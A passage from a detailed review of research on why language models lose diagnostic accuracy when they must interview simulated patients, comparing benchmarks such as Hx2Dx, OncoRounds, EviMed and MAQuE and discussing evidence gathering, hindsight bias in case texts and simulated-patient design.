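| GPT-6 Luna | 56.3 | 8.9 | 24% | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.1 | 3.8 | 15% | 21.0 |

A model that uses the evidence well may still recover only a small share of its lost accuracy. DeepSeek had little to gain from the swap, because it scored 50.3% with its own interviews and GLM scored 54.4% with the same kind of interview. The 85% of its loss that DeepSeek didn't recover could come from facts that neither model obtained.

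The four strongest models, including GLM, scored between 74.7% and 83.9% on the full cases but between 52.2% and 56.3% from GLM's interviews. GPT-6 Luna's lead nearly disappeared, as we would expect if the interviews lacked facts that reasoning could not replace. This could also happen if GLM's questions led every model toward the same wrong disease. Comparing the models' wrong answers would help to distinguish these explanations, because models that lack a decisive fact might guess different diseases.

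### Does most of the loss come from gathering evidence?

In the transfer experiment, the six models together recovered 94.0 of the 195.4 points they had lost in conversation, or 48%, when given GLM's interviews. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from gathering evidence rather than interpreting it, but this experiment alone doesn't establish that. Their conclusion also requires assuming that much of the remaining loss reflects missing evidence. That is plausible because GLM's interviews were incomplete too, but the full case also differs from an interview in other ways.

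The full case can include a test result that nearly establishes the diagnosis. Suppose the registry for the woman with the headache contains a biopsy of her temporal artery, and the report describes inflammation with giant cells. A model that reads the report hardly needs to reason about her jaw or scalp, whereas a model that interviews her sees it only after suspecting arteritis and ordering the biopsy. Not ordering it is still a failure to gather evidence, but its presence in the full case makes the high full-case score a weaker measure of how well the model could reason from the symptoms and early tests. The researchers acknowledge that some investigations in the full case may point to the diagnosis on their own.

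Memorization could also widen the gap, since the models may have seen some of the older case reports in training. The researchers note that an interview reduces this problem because it never presents the whole report. But that also means memory would probably help more with the full case than in an interview. Comparing cases from before and after each model was trained would show how much this matters.

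The experiment also changes the amount of evidence and its presentation at the same time:

| | All in one message | Spread over turns |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence | Full-case test | Not tested |
| Evidence from GLM's interview | Not tested | Transcript transfer |

Without the missing combinations, we can't tell how much of the remaining loss comes from spreading the facts across turns. In MINT, spreading them out reduced the strongest models' accuracy only slightly, but those models chose from listed answers to exam questions. *Hx2Dx* has no answer options, and its cases include images and may take 50 turns. Giving the models all the evidence over several turns would show whether spreading it out reduces accuracy more in *Hx2Dx*.

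GLM's transcripts may also help for reasons other than the evidence in them. In the full case, a weak model that misreads chest X-rays has to interpret them itself, but in the transfer it also gets GLM's written reading. Any improvement from that reading comes from better interpretation rather than better evidence gathering. GLM's questions can also suggest diagnoses. If GLM asks whether the woman's jaw aches when she chews, another model can infer that arteritis is possible even if she says no. Both kinds of help would make the weak models' recovered shares overstate the effect of missing evidence. The researchers could check this by removing the readings and presenting GLM's findings as a plain list.

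### Questions to the patient or tests?

In *Hx2Dx*, models gather evidence by ordering tests as well as questioning the patient. GLM ordered considerably more tests than any other model, so the other models may have gained mainly from its test results. Ravenda and colleagues nevertheless say that models mainly struggle to know what to ask. To separate the two skills, they could give each model GLM's conversation with the patient but let it order its own tests, then give it GLM's test results but let it question the patient itself.

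Accuracy by specialty suggests that tests matter. In conversation, the models averaged 26.9% on lung diseases, where diagnosis often depends on scans and breathing tests. They averaged 51.6% in endocrinology, the specialty in which GPT-4 lost the most accuracy in CRAFT-MD. The models may have done better here because they could order hormone tests. But there were only 35 endocrinology cases, and the lung cases may have been harder to diagnose even with all the evidence.

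Longer interviews weren't generally more accurate. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all 50 turns, yet their accuracies differed by 22 points. For most models, interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than successful ones and included about one more test, possibly because hard cases take longer and are more likely to end in errors. The researchers conclude that the value of each question or test matters more than the number. However, they measured the interviews by counting turns and tests, and didn't score how well each one separated the possible diseases.

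The comparison between interviewers is the best-supported part of the paper's conclusion. GPT-6 Luna ranked below GLM in conversation but diagnosed at least as well as GLM when given GLM's interviews, so its lower rank probably comes from how it conducts the encounter. The three weakest models also diagnosed much better from GLM's interviews than from their own, although the image readings and hints may account for some of the gain. Missing evidence may well explain most of the strong models' loss, but the experiment doesn't prove this or show that their main fault is in questioning the patient.

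### Identical dialogues in Twenty Questions

Another transfer experiment suggests that the weakness lies in interpreting the answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, had models play Twenty Questions, the game Salter compared diagnosis to in 1856. One model asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden target, such as an animal or a food. Another model, the examiner, answers yes or no, or says that the question has no clear answer.

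The researchers scored each question by the share of the remaining uncertainty it was expected to remove (its expected information gain divided by the current uncertainty). They calculated this score using a list of 405 possible targets, which the guessing model couldn't see. A model that could see the list could identify the target with nine perfect yes-or-no questions.

The table shows results for 111 common targets, in percent, with two different examiners.

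| Guessing model | Uncertainty removed per question, GPT-5-mini as examiner | Correct, GPT-5-mini as examiner | Correct, Qwen3-30B as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.5 | 54.1 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7 | 47.7 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.3 | 42.3 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.7 | 27.9 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.6 | 22.5 | 20.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15.6 | 17.1 | 20.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash's questions were only slightly more informative than Qwen3-30B's, but it identified the target about 19 to 20 percentage points more often, whichever model answered the questions. It may have made better use of the answers. GPT-5's lead over GPT-5-mini is less convincing because it disappeared when the examiner changed.

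Huang and colleagues tested this more directly by giving the same finished dialogues to different models and asking each to name the target. The stronger models identified it more often. Since every model had the same questions and answers, the differences in accuracy must come from how the models used that information or from what they already knew. In one failed game, for example, Qwen3-4B had good evidence that the target was a bear-like animal but kept returning to candidates that didn't fit.

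Wrong answers from the examiner probably did not cause most of the failures. In an audit of 111 games, the guessing model failed in 72%, but only one game contained an identifiable examiner error.

### Why the experiments place the weakness differently

The two transfers make different comparisons, but their results are compatible. Ravenda and colleagues measure how much a better interview helps by comparing a model's accuracy on its own interview with its accuracy on GLM's. Huang and colleagues compare different models on the same dialogue, which shows how much the models differ in using it.

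In *Hx2Dx*, the models' scores still ranged from 44.9% to 56.3% when they all used GLM's interviews. That 11.4-point spread is about a third of the 32.5-point spread when each model used its own interviews. The stronger models' advantage therefore doesn't come entirely from better interviewing.

The tasks also require different skills. In a difficult medical case, one biopsy can settle the diagnosis, so a model that doesn't order it can miss the diagnosis despite an otherwise good interview. In Twenty Questions, each answer reveals little, and the model must combine many of them to separate similar targets. We would therefore expect missing evidence to matter more in *Hx2Dx* and poor use of evidence to matter more in Twenty Questions. The game also has no equivalent of a full case, so it can't measure how much accuracy a model loses by having to ask questions.

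Other tasks in the same study also suggest that the difficulty lies in gathering information. In its logic puzzles, a model receives rules and a few facts about a person, Alice, and must find out whether she has some trait. For example, if anyone who is both plain and proud is smart, the model may need to ask about both traits to conclude that Alice is smart. The researchers recorded whether the model had obtained enough facts to determine the answer, separately from whether it answered correctly.

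Qwen3-30B obtained enough facts in only 27.5% of the puzzles with three necessary facts missing. It still answered 61.8% correctly, but guessing would get half of these yes-or-no puzzles right. When the researchers supplied the missing facts, its accuracy rose to 97.6%, so the model could reason from the facts but often failed to get them. GPT-5 obtained enough facts in 95.5% of the same puzzles, so not all models have this weakness.

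Models did poorly partly because they stopped asking questions too early. When asked how many facts were missing from puzzles that lacked two, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. The researchers then took puzzles that lacked three facts and rejected any answer given before the third question. With this rule, Qwen3-30B obtained enough facts in 53.2% of the puzzles, almost twice as many as before. GPT-5-mini improved only from 85.8% to 88.7%, which was not a significant change. A poor first question mattered less than stopping early. Models that found a useful question on their second try did nearly as well as those that began with one.

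The study's clinical tasks show both weaknesses together. Huang and colleagues took decision trees from medical textbooks and guidelines, hid the last few findings on a path, and let the models ask for them. The best predictor of a model's accuracy was how many of the necessary findings it obtained, followed by whether it asked for them in the right order. The table shows GPT-5-mini's results when three findings were missing.

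| Findings obtained | Order | Accuracy (%) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Correct | 82.0 | 61 |
| All | Incorrect | 61.7 | 60 |
| Some missing | Correct | 52.9 | 210 |
| Some missing | Incorrect | 25.8 | 31 |

The order may not have caused all of these differences, since a model that knows the decision tree is likely to ask in the right order and also choose the right answer. In cases where GPT-5-mini had every finding in the right order, it was still wrong 18% of the time. Giving it the decision trees raised its accuracy in such cases to 97.9%, so many of the remaining errors probably came from not knowing what the findings implied.

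*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured both interviewing and diagnosing skill by pairing each of two interviewing systems with each of two diagnosing systems. Both interviewing systems questioned all 53 simulated psychiatric patients, and both diagnosing systems read all the transcripts. In each comparison, the systems used the same underlying model but had different instructions and tools.

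Mohammadi and colleagues later compared only the two complete systems on 81 new cases. The system with added tools and guidance ranked the right diagnosis first in 60.5% of cases, compared with 51.9% for the simpler one. Unlike the crossed design, this test can't separate how much of the 8.6-point difference came from interviewing and how much from diagnosis.

Fully crossing the seven models in *Hx2Dx* would mean having each one diagnose from every model's interviews. GLM would then diagnose from Llama 4 Scout's interviews, which Llama diagnosed correctly in fewer than a quarter of cases. If GLM did hardly better, Llama's interviews would be the main problem. If GLM came close to its usual accuracy of 54.4%, Llama must have had much of the evidence it needed and failed to use it.

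## Which facts do models fail to ask for?

Models miss examination findings and test results more often than symptoms, and they often miss the fact that would help most. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) let a model request facts from case files one at a time. In 65% of cases, the model still lacked the fact it later ranked as most useful after making six requests. Some of these misses occurred because the software that answered the requests returned the wrong fact or none. Missing facts can't fully explain low accuracy in conversation, since some models gather more facts than others and still diagnose worse.

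### Symptoms are easier to obtain than test results

*AI Hospital* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models, all now outdated, on 506 cases from Chinese medical records. GPT-3.5 played the patient and also reported examination results on request. After each interview, the tested model wrote a report. GPT-4 graded each part of the report on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100.

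When GPT-4 played the doctor, it scored 69.0 for the symptoms it collected but only 25.1 for examinations. The other six models also scored at least 31 points lower for examinations than for symptoms. GPT-4's diagnoses scored 29.4, compared with 58.9 when it read the whole record.

Symptoms may simply be easier to collect. A patient can mention several in reply to one question, whereas a test result appears only if the doctor names the test. But missing tests did matter. The researchers reviewed 219 cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis received the lowest grade:

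- In 99 cases (45%), GPT-4 had left out a necessary examination, such as the abdominal ultrasound that would have shown a patient's gallstones.
- In 52 (24%), it had looked only at a complication, such as swollen feet, and overlooked the underlying disease, such as diabetes.
- In 68 (31%), it had reached the wrong conclusion even with complete information.

Chiu and colleagues later found that newer models were also worse at choosing tests than at choosing questions for the patient.

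### What a model picks after seeing the whole case

Ling's experiment tests whether a model recognizes the useful facts when it sees them. First, the model sees only the opening complaint and requests one piece of information at a time. Software compares the wording of each request with the facts in the case file and returns at most one fact. Separately, the same model reads every fact in the file, but not the reference diagnosis, and ranks the most useful facts. At each step, a fresh call to the model names the disease from the opening complaint and the facts chosen so far.

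The table shows diagnostic accuracy in percent and the difference in percentage points. The 181 cases are ones that the model had diagnosed correctly from the complete file.

| Requests made or facts chosen | Cases | Model's own requests | Facts chosen in hindsight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | 18.8 | 55.8 | 37.0 |
| 3 | 181 | 33.1 | 73.5 | 40.3 |
| 6 | 181 | 42.0 | 75.7 | 33.7 |
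| 12 | 181 | 52.5 | 77.3 | 24.9 |
| 12 | 140 | 47.9 | 77.1 | 29.3 |

The paper is inconsistent about which model this was. Its main text names GPT-5.5, but its appendices, which give exact model identifiers and settings, list DeepSeek V3.2 as the model that made the requests, ranked the facts and diagnosed, and GPT-5.5 as the grader. The figures are therefore almost certainly for DeepSeek V3.2.

The twelve-request results are also uncertain, because the paper reports them for all 181 cases, but according to an appendix the main experiment ended after six requests. The better-documented figures come from the 140 cases with at least twelve facts to find. Both sets of figures show a large difference that shrinks as the model makes more requests.

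### Repeated and fruitless requests

In one case, a 22-year-old man had two days of pain and swelling in his ring finger. He had torn the tendon that bends the fingertip, an injury known as jersey finger. In hindsight, the model ranked two facts highest: the finger had caught in another player's jersey, and he couldn't bend its last joint. It had learned neither fact from its six requests, and it diagnosed an infected joint.

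Yet the model had asked about both. In its third request, it asked about the finger's appearance and range of motion, but the software returned a finding of tenderness that the model already had. In its sixth, it asked about fever and injury history, but the software found no match. When the model requested a blood count, it received a blood pressure reading.

Across the 181 cases, 25.3% of the model's 1,086 requests returned a fact it already had, and another 16.0% matched nothing. As a result, three requests produced only 2.09 new facts on average, and six produced 3.52. Some requests added nothing because the model repeated an earlier question and others because the software misinterpreted them, but Ling doesn't separate the two causes.

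When a request matched nothing, the next one succeeded 65.4% of the time if the model stayed with the same kind of information, such as physical examination, and 27.6% if it switched. The model stayed only 26 times, but one explanation is that it reworded its request and the software could match the new wording. When a request returned a fact the model already had, switching worked better than staying (49.7% against 17.1%).

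Ling also replaced the free requests with a menu of 103 items, such as a skin examination, and revealed each result only after the model chose that item. On 120 cases, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% with either free requests or the menu, compared with 75.0% for facts chosen in hindsight. So the model's difficulty isn't just thinking of a question or putting it into words.

The menu doesn't rule out faulty matching, however, because the same software looked up the chosen items. With the menu, 122 of 720 choices matched nothing, about as many as before (118). In one lupus case, the model chose the skin examination three times and got nothing, although the file described the butterfly-shaped rash on the woman's face.

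### Too few facts or the wrong ones?

Repeats and failed matches left the model with fewer facts than it had in the hindsight comparison. To correct for this, Ling shortened each hindsight list to the number of facts the model had obtained in that case. Accuracy with the hindsight facts fell from 73.5% to 63.0%, still 29.8 points above the 33.1% from the model's own requests. Having fewer facts therefore explains about a quarter of the original 40.3-point difference, and most of the rest must come from which facts the model had.

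The order of the facts could matter too, because useful facts that arrive early can improve every later diagnosis. On 100 cases, Ling averaged accuracy over the first six steps for four sequences:

| Facts | Order | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's own requests | As obtained | 34.3 |
| From the model's own requests | Most useful first | 43.7 |
| Chosen in hindsight | Most useful first | 70.3 |
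| Chosen in hindsight | Most useful last | 44.3 |

Reordering the model's own facts raised accuracy by 9.3 points, and replacing them with the hindsight facts raised it by another 26.7. Poor ordering therefore can't explain most of the difference. But not all of the 26.7 points came from choosing better facts, because each hindsight list had six facts and the model's own lists usually had fewer.

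### Adding one missed fact

A missed fact matters for accuracy only if it would have changed the diagnosis. To test this, Ling took 114 cases in which the model had made three requests, missed the top-ranked fact and given the wrong diagnosis. When given that fact, the model diagnosed 19 of the cases correctly (16.7%). When given some other unseen fact from the same case instead, it diagnosed only 6 correctly (5.3%), so having one more fact or a second attempt doesn't fully explain the improvement.

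One of these patients was a three-year-old with recurrent skin lesions, whom the model had diagnosed with eczema. After Ling added an abnormal result from a test of the child's white blood cells, the model correctly diagnosed chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder. Adding the child's breathing rate instead did not change the diagnosis.

The other 95 cases stayed wrong even with the top-ranked fact. In many of them, one fact wasn't enough. In 61 of the 114 cases, the model couldn't name the disease from the opening complaint and the top-ranked fact alone, and adding that fact to its earlier findings helped no more than adding the other fact.

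A later test on 33 cases found a larger effect. Ling added each of the three top-ranked facts at five points in the sequence of requests. On average, the share of cases corrected was 38.8 percentage points higher with the first-ranked fact than with a comparison fact, 24.8 points higher with the second and 10.3 points higher with the third. The model's ranking therefore reflects how much the facts help it.

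However, the size of the effect differed between the two tests. When Ling added the first-ranked fact after three requests, the addition corrected 39.4% of the 33 cases but only 16.7% of the 114. Missing facts clearly cause some wrong diagnoses, but we can't tell from these tests how many.

### Why hindsight exaggerates the problem

In a real interview, a doctor must choose which facts to seek before seeing them. For a man with a two-month cough, the model's top-ranked fact was a tissue report describing the fungus that causes Valley fever. A doctor would need a reason to order the biopsy before seeing that report. Ling withheld the reference diagnosis from the ranking step, but the model could often work it out from the file. Even a perfect interviewer would therefore do worse in some cases than a model that chooses facts in hindsight, and that part of the difference isn't a fault in the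 model's questions.

Including only cases that the model had solved from the complete file can also enlarge the difference. Ling started with 320 cases, kept the 190 that the model solved, and then removed nine of those for other reasons. Hindsight facts would probably have helped less in the excluded cases, because the model had failed most of them even with every fact available. If it had solved none of the 139 excluded cases by either method, the difference after three steps would have been 23 points instead of 40.

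Results from other models suggest that the difference is common but often smaller. On 59 cases that four models shared, the difference after three steps was 23.7 percentage points for GLM 5.2, 20.3 for DeepSeek V3.2, 18.6 for GPT-5.5 and 8.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini's difference could be due to chance. In an earlier comparison of ten models with a looser procedure, average accuracy was 74.2% when the models chose what to request and 86.5% when the facts were chosen in hindsight.

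### Ending the search too soon

Models also miss facts because they stop looking. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on OncoRounds, a set of 20 difficult blood-cancer cases that a specialist wrote for the study. Each case has three rounds: an outpatient visit, a hospital workup, and a final round in which genetic and other detailed results become available. The model requests one item per turn until it decides to give a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. The overall score is the average for these three parts, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, 68.1%.

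The table shows averages across all models. Coverage here means evidence coverage within each round.

| Round | Requests | Coverage (%) | Diagnosis correct (%) | Partly correct (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visit | 7.5 | 56.8 | 48.7 | 34.3 | 17.0 |
| Hospital workup | 4.2 | 56.7 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 6.7 |
| Final round | 1.8 | 25.7 | 41.6 | 46.8 | 11.6 |

In the final round, several models requested only one or two items and didn't read the genetic tests, which can determine the treatment. Braitsch and colleagues call this search satisficing, which means ending a search after finding one plausible explanation. For instance, a model that has identified acute myeloid leukemia may not look for the subtype, which is a form of premature commitment even if the broad diagnosis is right.

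The models with higher coverage also had higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.69. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by a failure to seek information, not by a lack of medical knowledge. But the correlation can't show this, because the models never received the complete cases. It is compatible with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 95% when given every result, which would mean that having to request them lowered its score by 27 points. It is also compatible with a score of only 70%, which would mean that the requests lowered its score by 2 points and nearly all its errors have other causes.

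Medical knowledge could even produce the correlation. A model that has learned how an FLT3 mutation affects leukemia treatment would be more likely to request the genetic test and to use the result correctly. More knowledgeable models would then request more information and score higher, even if the extra information contributed little to their scores.

The grading suggests that the models' knowledge also mattered. In the final round, full credit often required the current classification of the disease, its risk category and the patient's treatment history. In one case, Grok 4 named the right leukemia and mutation but received only partial credit, partly because it used an older classification. Correct and wrong diagnoses both became less common between the first and last rounds, and this stricter standard helps explain the drop in correct ones.

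### Gathering more facts but diagnosing worse

*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) compares diagnosis from the complete file with diagnosis after an interview, which OncoRounds does not. Its benchmark, EviMed, contains 1,000 cases from five sources, with each case split into single facts. Ten models diagnosed every case both ways. In the interview, they could question a simulated patient and order tests over up to 16 turns. On average, accuracy was about 20 points lower after the interview.

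The table gives averages over the five sources for six of the models.

| Model | Complete file (%) | Interview (%) | Gap (points) | Evidence coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.0 | 56.8 | 24.2 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.9 | 40.7 | 34.2 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.8 | 46.5 | 24.3 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 22.3 | 14.2 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9 | 26.5 | 9.4 | 53.0 |
| Meditron3-8B | 37.9 | 12.9 | 25.0 | 29.7 |

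The last two models are the clearest sign that gathering evidence matters. Meditron3-8B is Llama-3.1-8B with further training on medical data. The two were about equally accurate with the complete file, but in the interview Meditron obtained far fewer facts and diagnosed only half as many cases correctly as Llama. The medical training may have made it worse at asking questions, or at following the rules of a long exchange.

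GPT-5 had lower coverage of the facts than Qwen2.5-7B but diagnosed more than twice as many cases correctly. It may have needed less evidence, or the facts it asked for may have been more useful. Coverage can't distinguish these explanations because, like slot coverage in MedRoundsQA, it counts every fact equally.

Across all ten models, the correlation between average coverage and average accuracy in the interview is only about 0.25, and it becomes negative if Meditron is left out. Coverage therefore predicts accuracy much less well here than in OncoRounds. Long and colleagues did find higher coverage in successful interviews than in failed ones on the two hardest sets of cases, but this may be because some cases are easier both to investigate and to diagnose.

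Long and colleagues also had one model ask the questions and another diagnose. The diagnosing model checked whether the evidence was sufficient and, if not, had the first model ask more questions. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| | GPT-5-mini diagnoses | Qwen2.5-7B diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini asks | 51.5 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B asks | 58.2 | 26.6 |

Changing the diagnosing model shifted accuracy by 24 to 32 points, while changing the model that asked the questions shifted it by less than 7. GPT-5-mini did better with Qwen2.5-7B's questions than with its own, but Qwen2.5-7B gained almost nothing from GPT-5-mini's questions. For this pair, the ability to use the evidence affected accuracy more than which model collected it. But the diagnosing model also identified missing information, so some of its effect on accuracy came from directing the questions.

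### Omissions that don't affect the diagnosis

Accuracy scores can't reveal every important omission. In one consultation from *AIPatient Arena* (2026), the model asked again about heart failure, which it had already established, but never asked about allergies, family history or social history. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists similar mistakes, such as suggesting an antidepressant without asking about drug allergies, or not asking what other medicines the patient takes.

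These individual examples don't show how often models make such mistakes. But the answers to these questions often don't affect the diagnosis, so a model could skip the questions in every interview, diagnose every patient correctly and still recommend a drug that harms a patient.

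## How much of the gap is made by the test itself?

Part of the gap probably comes from the way researchers build the tests, but no study has separated that part from the rest. A written case can contain clues that its author included only because they already knew the diagnosis, which raises accuracy on the complete case. A simulated patient can deny a symptom that a real patient would report, which lowers accuracy in conversation. Other features make the gap look smaller than it is, such as an opening message that almost settles the diagnosis.

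### Cases written after the diagnosis

Test cases from real hospitals usually come from discharge summaries, which doctors write when the patient leaves. By then they know what was wrong. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much easier such texts are to diagnose than the information recorded when the patient arrived. They used 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, one of AgentClinic's sources, and compared these texts for each patient:

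- **Complaint:** the patient's sex and main complaint.
- **Arrival record:** the same, plus the vital signs, pain score and urgency from the emergency department's first assessment, and the patient's allergies, past illnesses and family history.
- **Benchmark summary:** a short account that a language model wrote from the hospital record, following the instructions of an existing benchmark. A filter rejected summaries that gave away the diagnosis.
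- **Discharge history:** the part of the discharge summary that comes before the physical examination.

Four small open-weight models read one text at a time and ranked 50 groups of diseases. The table shows the percentage of texts for which they ranked the right group first.

| Text | As written | Diagnosis names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 25.2 | 20.1 |
| Arrival record | 25.4 | 21.4 |
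| Benchmark summary | 39.7 | 36.1 |
| Discharge history | 45.3 | 41.7 |

The summary scored about 14 points higher than the arrival record, and the discharge history scored about 20 points higher than the arrival record. Deleting disease names lowered all the scores by a few points but left these differences unchanged, because most of the clues are symptoms. One of the most informative words was "melena", the medical term for black, tarry stools, which suggest bleeding in the digestive tract.

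In an invented example from Zhu and colleagues, a 68-year-old woman arrives with weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The summary written later lists two days of black stools and daily ibuprofen for her knee. It never mentions bleeding, so a filter that checks for the diagnosis would let the summary through.

A doctor could also have learned about the stools by asking her on arrival. MIMIC-IV contains no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so the arrival record lacks the patient's own account of the present illness. The 14 points therefore come partly from details that an author selected because they fit the known diagnosis, and partly from details that any decent interview would have produced. Only the selected details reflect hindsight, so the researchers call the difference an upper bound on its effect.

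The true effect of hindsight could be much smaller. Adding vital signs and past illnesses to the complaint barely improved diagnostic accuracy, so the summaries probably helped mainly by describing the present illness, which is what a doctor's questions are supposed to bring out.

The difference seems real. It first appeared in an exploratory analysis, and repeating the test on 1,091 other patients gave differences of 11 and 18 points. Rewriting the arrival record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the style of the text explains little. With a different prompt, however, the differences for one model shrank to 10 and 7 points. They also varied by disease, with summaries raising accuracy by 48 points for intestinal obstruction but not at all for headache, where the complaint is already the diagnosis.

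### Which score does hindsight raise?

Zhu and colleagues also let six models order up to eight examinations and tests, and gave them the real results from the record. These models had no patient to question. On average, they diagnosed 30.7% of cases correctly when they started from the arrival record, 37.9% from the summary and 43.2% from the discharge history.

Four of these models had also taken the reading test, where they scored about 14 points higher with the summary than with the arrival record. That gap fell to 7.5 points when they could order tests, probably because the results supplied some of the same information. Hindsight in the text may therefore raise a model's score more when it only reads the case than when it can gather evidence itself.

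The six models ranked almost the same on the arrival record and the summary, with only two models with similar scores swapping places. The summary raised every model's score by 5 to 9 points, while scores from the arrival record ranged from 22.5% to 38.7%. A roughly equal gain makes all the scores too high but rarely changes their order. A test built from such summaries can therefore still show which model is better, even if it is a poor guide to how often the model would be right in an emergency department.

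In a conversational test, how much a telling detail affects the gap depends on where the test puts it. If a symptom such as black stools is in the patient's script, a model in conversation has to ask about it, while a model that reads the full case always sees it. Suppose such details would let models solve 10 more cases in 100 from the full text, and models in conversation ask about them half the time. Accuracy would then rise by 10 points with the full text but by only about 5 in conversation, so the gap would grow by about 5 points.

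A model questioning a patient doesn't need to ask for details that are already in the opening message. *Doctorina MedBench* (Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues, 2026), a company's test of its own medical system, compared that system with a simply prompted GPT-5 on 254 synthetic cases. GPT-5 averaged 0.66 exchanges with the patient per case, yet it diagnosed 86.6% correctly. The company's system averaged almost 12 exchanges and scored 91.3%. The opening messages, some of which came with laboratory reports or images, must have contained enough to diagnose most of these patients.

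The opening message in a test can also be less useful than a real patient's. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) assembles a large set of cases for diagnostic conversations, partly from DDXPlus, a collection of 1.3 million synthetic patients. In the DDXPlus cases, the opening complaint is a random item from the patient's list of findings. A patient with arteritis might open with something minor and leave out the headache that would have brought her to a doctor.

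Among patients admitted to the hospital, Chouayfati and colleagues kept only those whose final diagnosis matched one that the emergency doctors had already made. They considered it unfair to expect a model to find a disease that the doctors couldn't identify at that stage. This removes cases that only a later test could solve, where a model with the full file would have a large advantage. They acknowledge that this selection may favor the models.

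### Memorized cases

Memorized cases could widen the gap in other tests as well as in *Hx2Dx*. A model might recall the answer when it recognizes a vignette's wording, but in conversation the same facts appear in a different order and in different words.

The little evidence available doesn't show that using public cases affects the gap. In CRAFT-MD, GPT-4's free-response gap was about the same on newly written skin cases as on public ones, but this comparison covers one old model and only 100 new cases.

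Memorization might also help in an interview. If a model recognizes an unusual case from its first sentence, it could use what it memorized to choose its next questions. Chouayfati and colleagues' collection includes 415 published case reports that models have probably seen. They suggest testing whether models do better on these reports than on the other cases, but haven't yet done so. To measure the effect on the gap, the models would also have to diagnose the same reports from the full text.

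### Patients who reveal too much or too little

A language model playing a patient tends to volunteer too much information. *Patients With Personality* (Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a man who has chest pain. When the doctor asks what brings him in, a typical simulated patient lists the pain's severity and where it spreads, his blood pressure, his diabetes, his medications and his father's fatal heart attack. The paper's own simulated patient answers that his chest hurts, and mentions his father's heart attack only when the doctor asks about the family.

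*The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang et al., 2025) measured how much such differences matter. Its benchmark, MAQuE, divides each patient's file into single facts, so the researchers can control how many the patient reveals at once. GPT-4o-mini questioned and diagnosed the simulated patients as the researchers made them more realistic. Each row in the table adds one behavior to those above it. The coverage score is a language model's rating of how much of the relevant information the questions brought out.

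| Simulated patient | Accuracy (%) | Coverage score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers plainly from the file | 57.6 | 51.3 |
| Reveals at most three facts per reply | 56.8 | 43.8 |
| Uses vague, everyday language | 52.0 | 39.7 |
| Forgets, misunderstands or gets upset | 51.4 | 39.5 |

Together, the three behaviors lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, 4.8 of which came from vague language. The limit of three facts per reply cut coverage noticeably but hardly affected accuracy, so most of the withheld facts probably weren't decisive. The last step also made little difference, although it included patients who misunderstood multi-part questions.

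Real patients speak vaguely, so the lower score may be more realistic. If so, tests with an articulate patient underestimate the gap.

Gong and colleagues also had GPT-5 diagnose from other models' interviews with the realistic patients. It got 85.2% right from the full files, 40.4% from the complaint alone and 69.2% from GPT-4o's interviews, which gave the highest score of the interviews tested. That score is still 16 points below the full-file score. If realistic behavior lowered it by the same 6 points as it did GPT-4o-mini's, a gap of about 10 points would remain with the plainly speaking patient. This is a rough estimate, because the effect may depend on which models ask and diagnose.

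A model's score in conversation also depends on which model plays the patient. GPT-4's accuracy in AgentClinic fell when a different model took over that role. Zhu and colleagues report that an audit called PULSE-CARE (Dutta and colleagues, 2026) also found substantial changes in scores after swapping the simulated patient. The full-case score involves no simulated patient, so the size of the gap changes with the choice of patient model.

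*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) found more stable results. Accuracy changed in much the same way over the conversation when DeepSeek-Chat played the patient instead of GPT-4o. But the tested models only had to choose the right hospital department. A vague answer about a headache may be enough to send a patient to neurology and still leave several diseases possible.

### When the file has no answer

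A case file doesn't contain the answer to every sensible question, so the test's designers have to decide what the patient says when the answer is missing. CRAFT-MD's patient sometimes denied symptoms that the vignette never mentioned. A false denial can leave the model worse off than if it had never asked. In the earlier headache example, a false "no" about jaw pain would lower the probability of arteritis from 50% to 10%, whereas "I'm not sure" would leave it close to 50%.

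Whether a simulated patient's denial of a symptom is false depends on the source of the case. DDXPlus generates each synthetic patient with a complete list of findings, so the patient is right to deny any symptom that isn't listed. A case report may omit a symptom for lack of space, so the patient may be wrong to deny it. In *MTDiag*, the simulated patient picks its answers from a pool of ready-made replies, which prevents it from inventing symptoms but can't supply a fact omitted from the case.

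Missing test results pose the same problem. *Hx2Dx* reports them as unavailable, while AgentClinic and VivaBench report them as normal. Other benchmarks have a language model invent a plausible result. Zhu and colleagues checked how much diagnostic information such inventions contain. They trained statistical models to predict diagnoses from real laboratory results, then applied them to the invented ones:

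- Language models that had only received instructions to invent results preserved 16% to 62% of the information in the real ones, depending on the model and the method of measurement.
- Models trained on hospital records preserved 70% to 84%.

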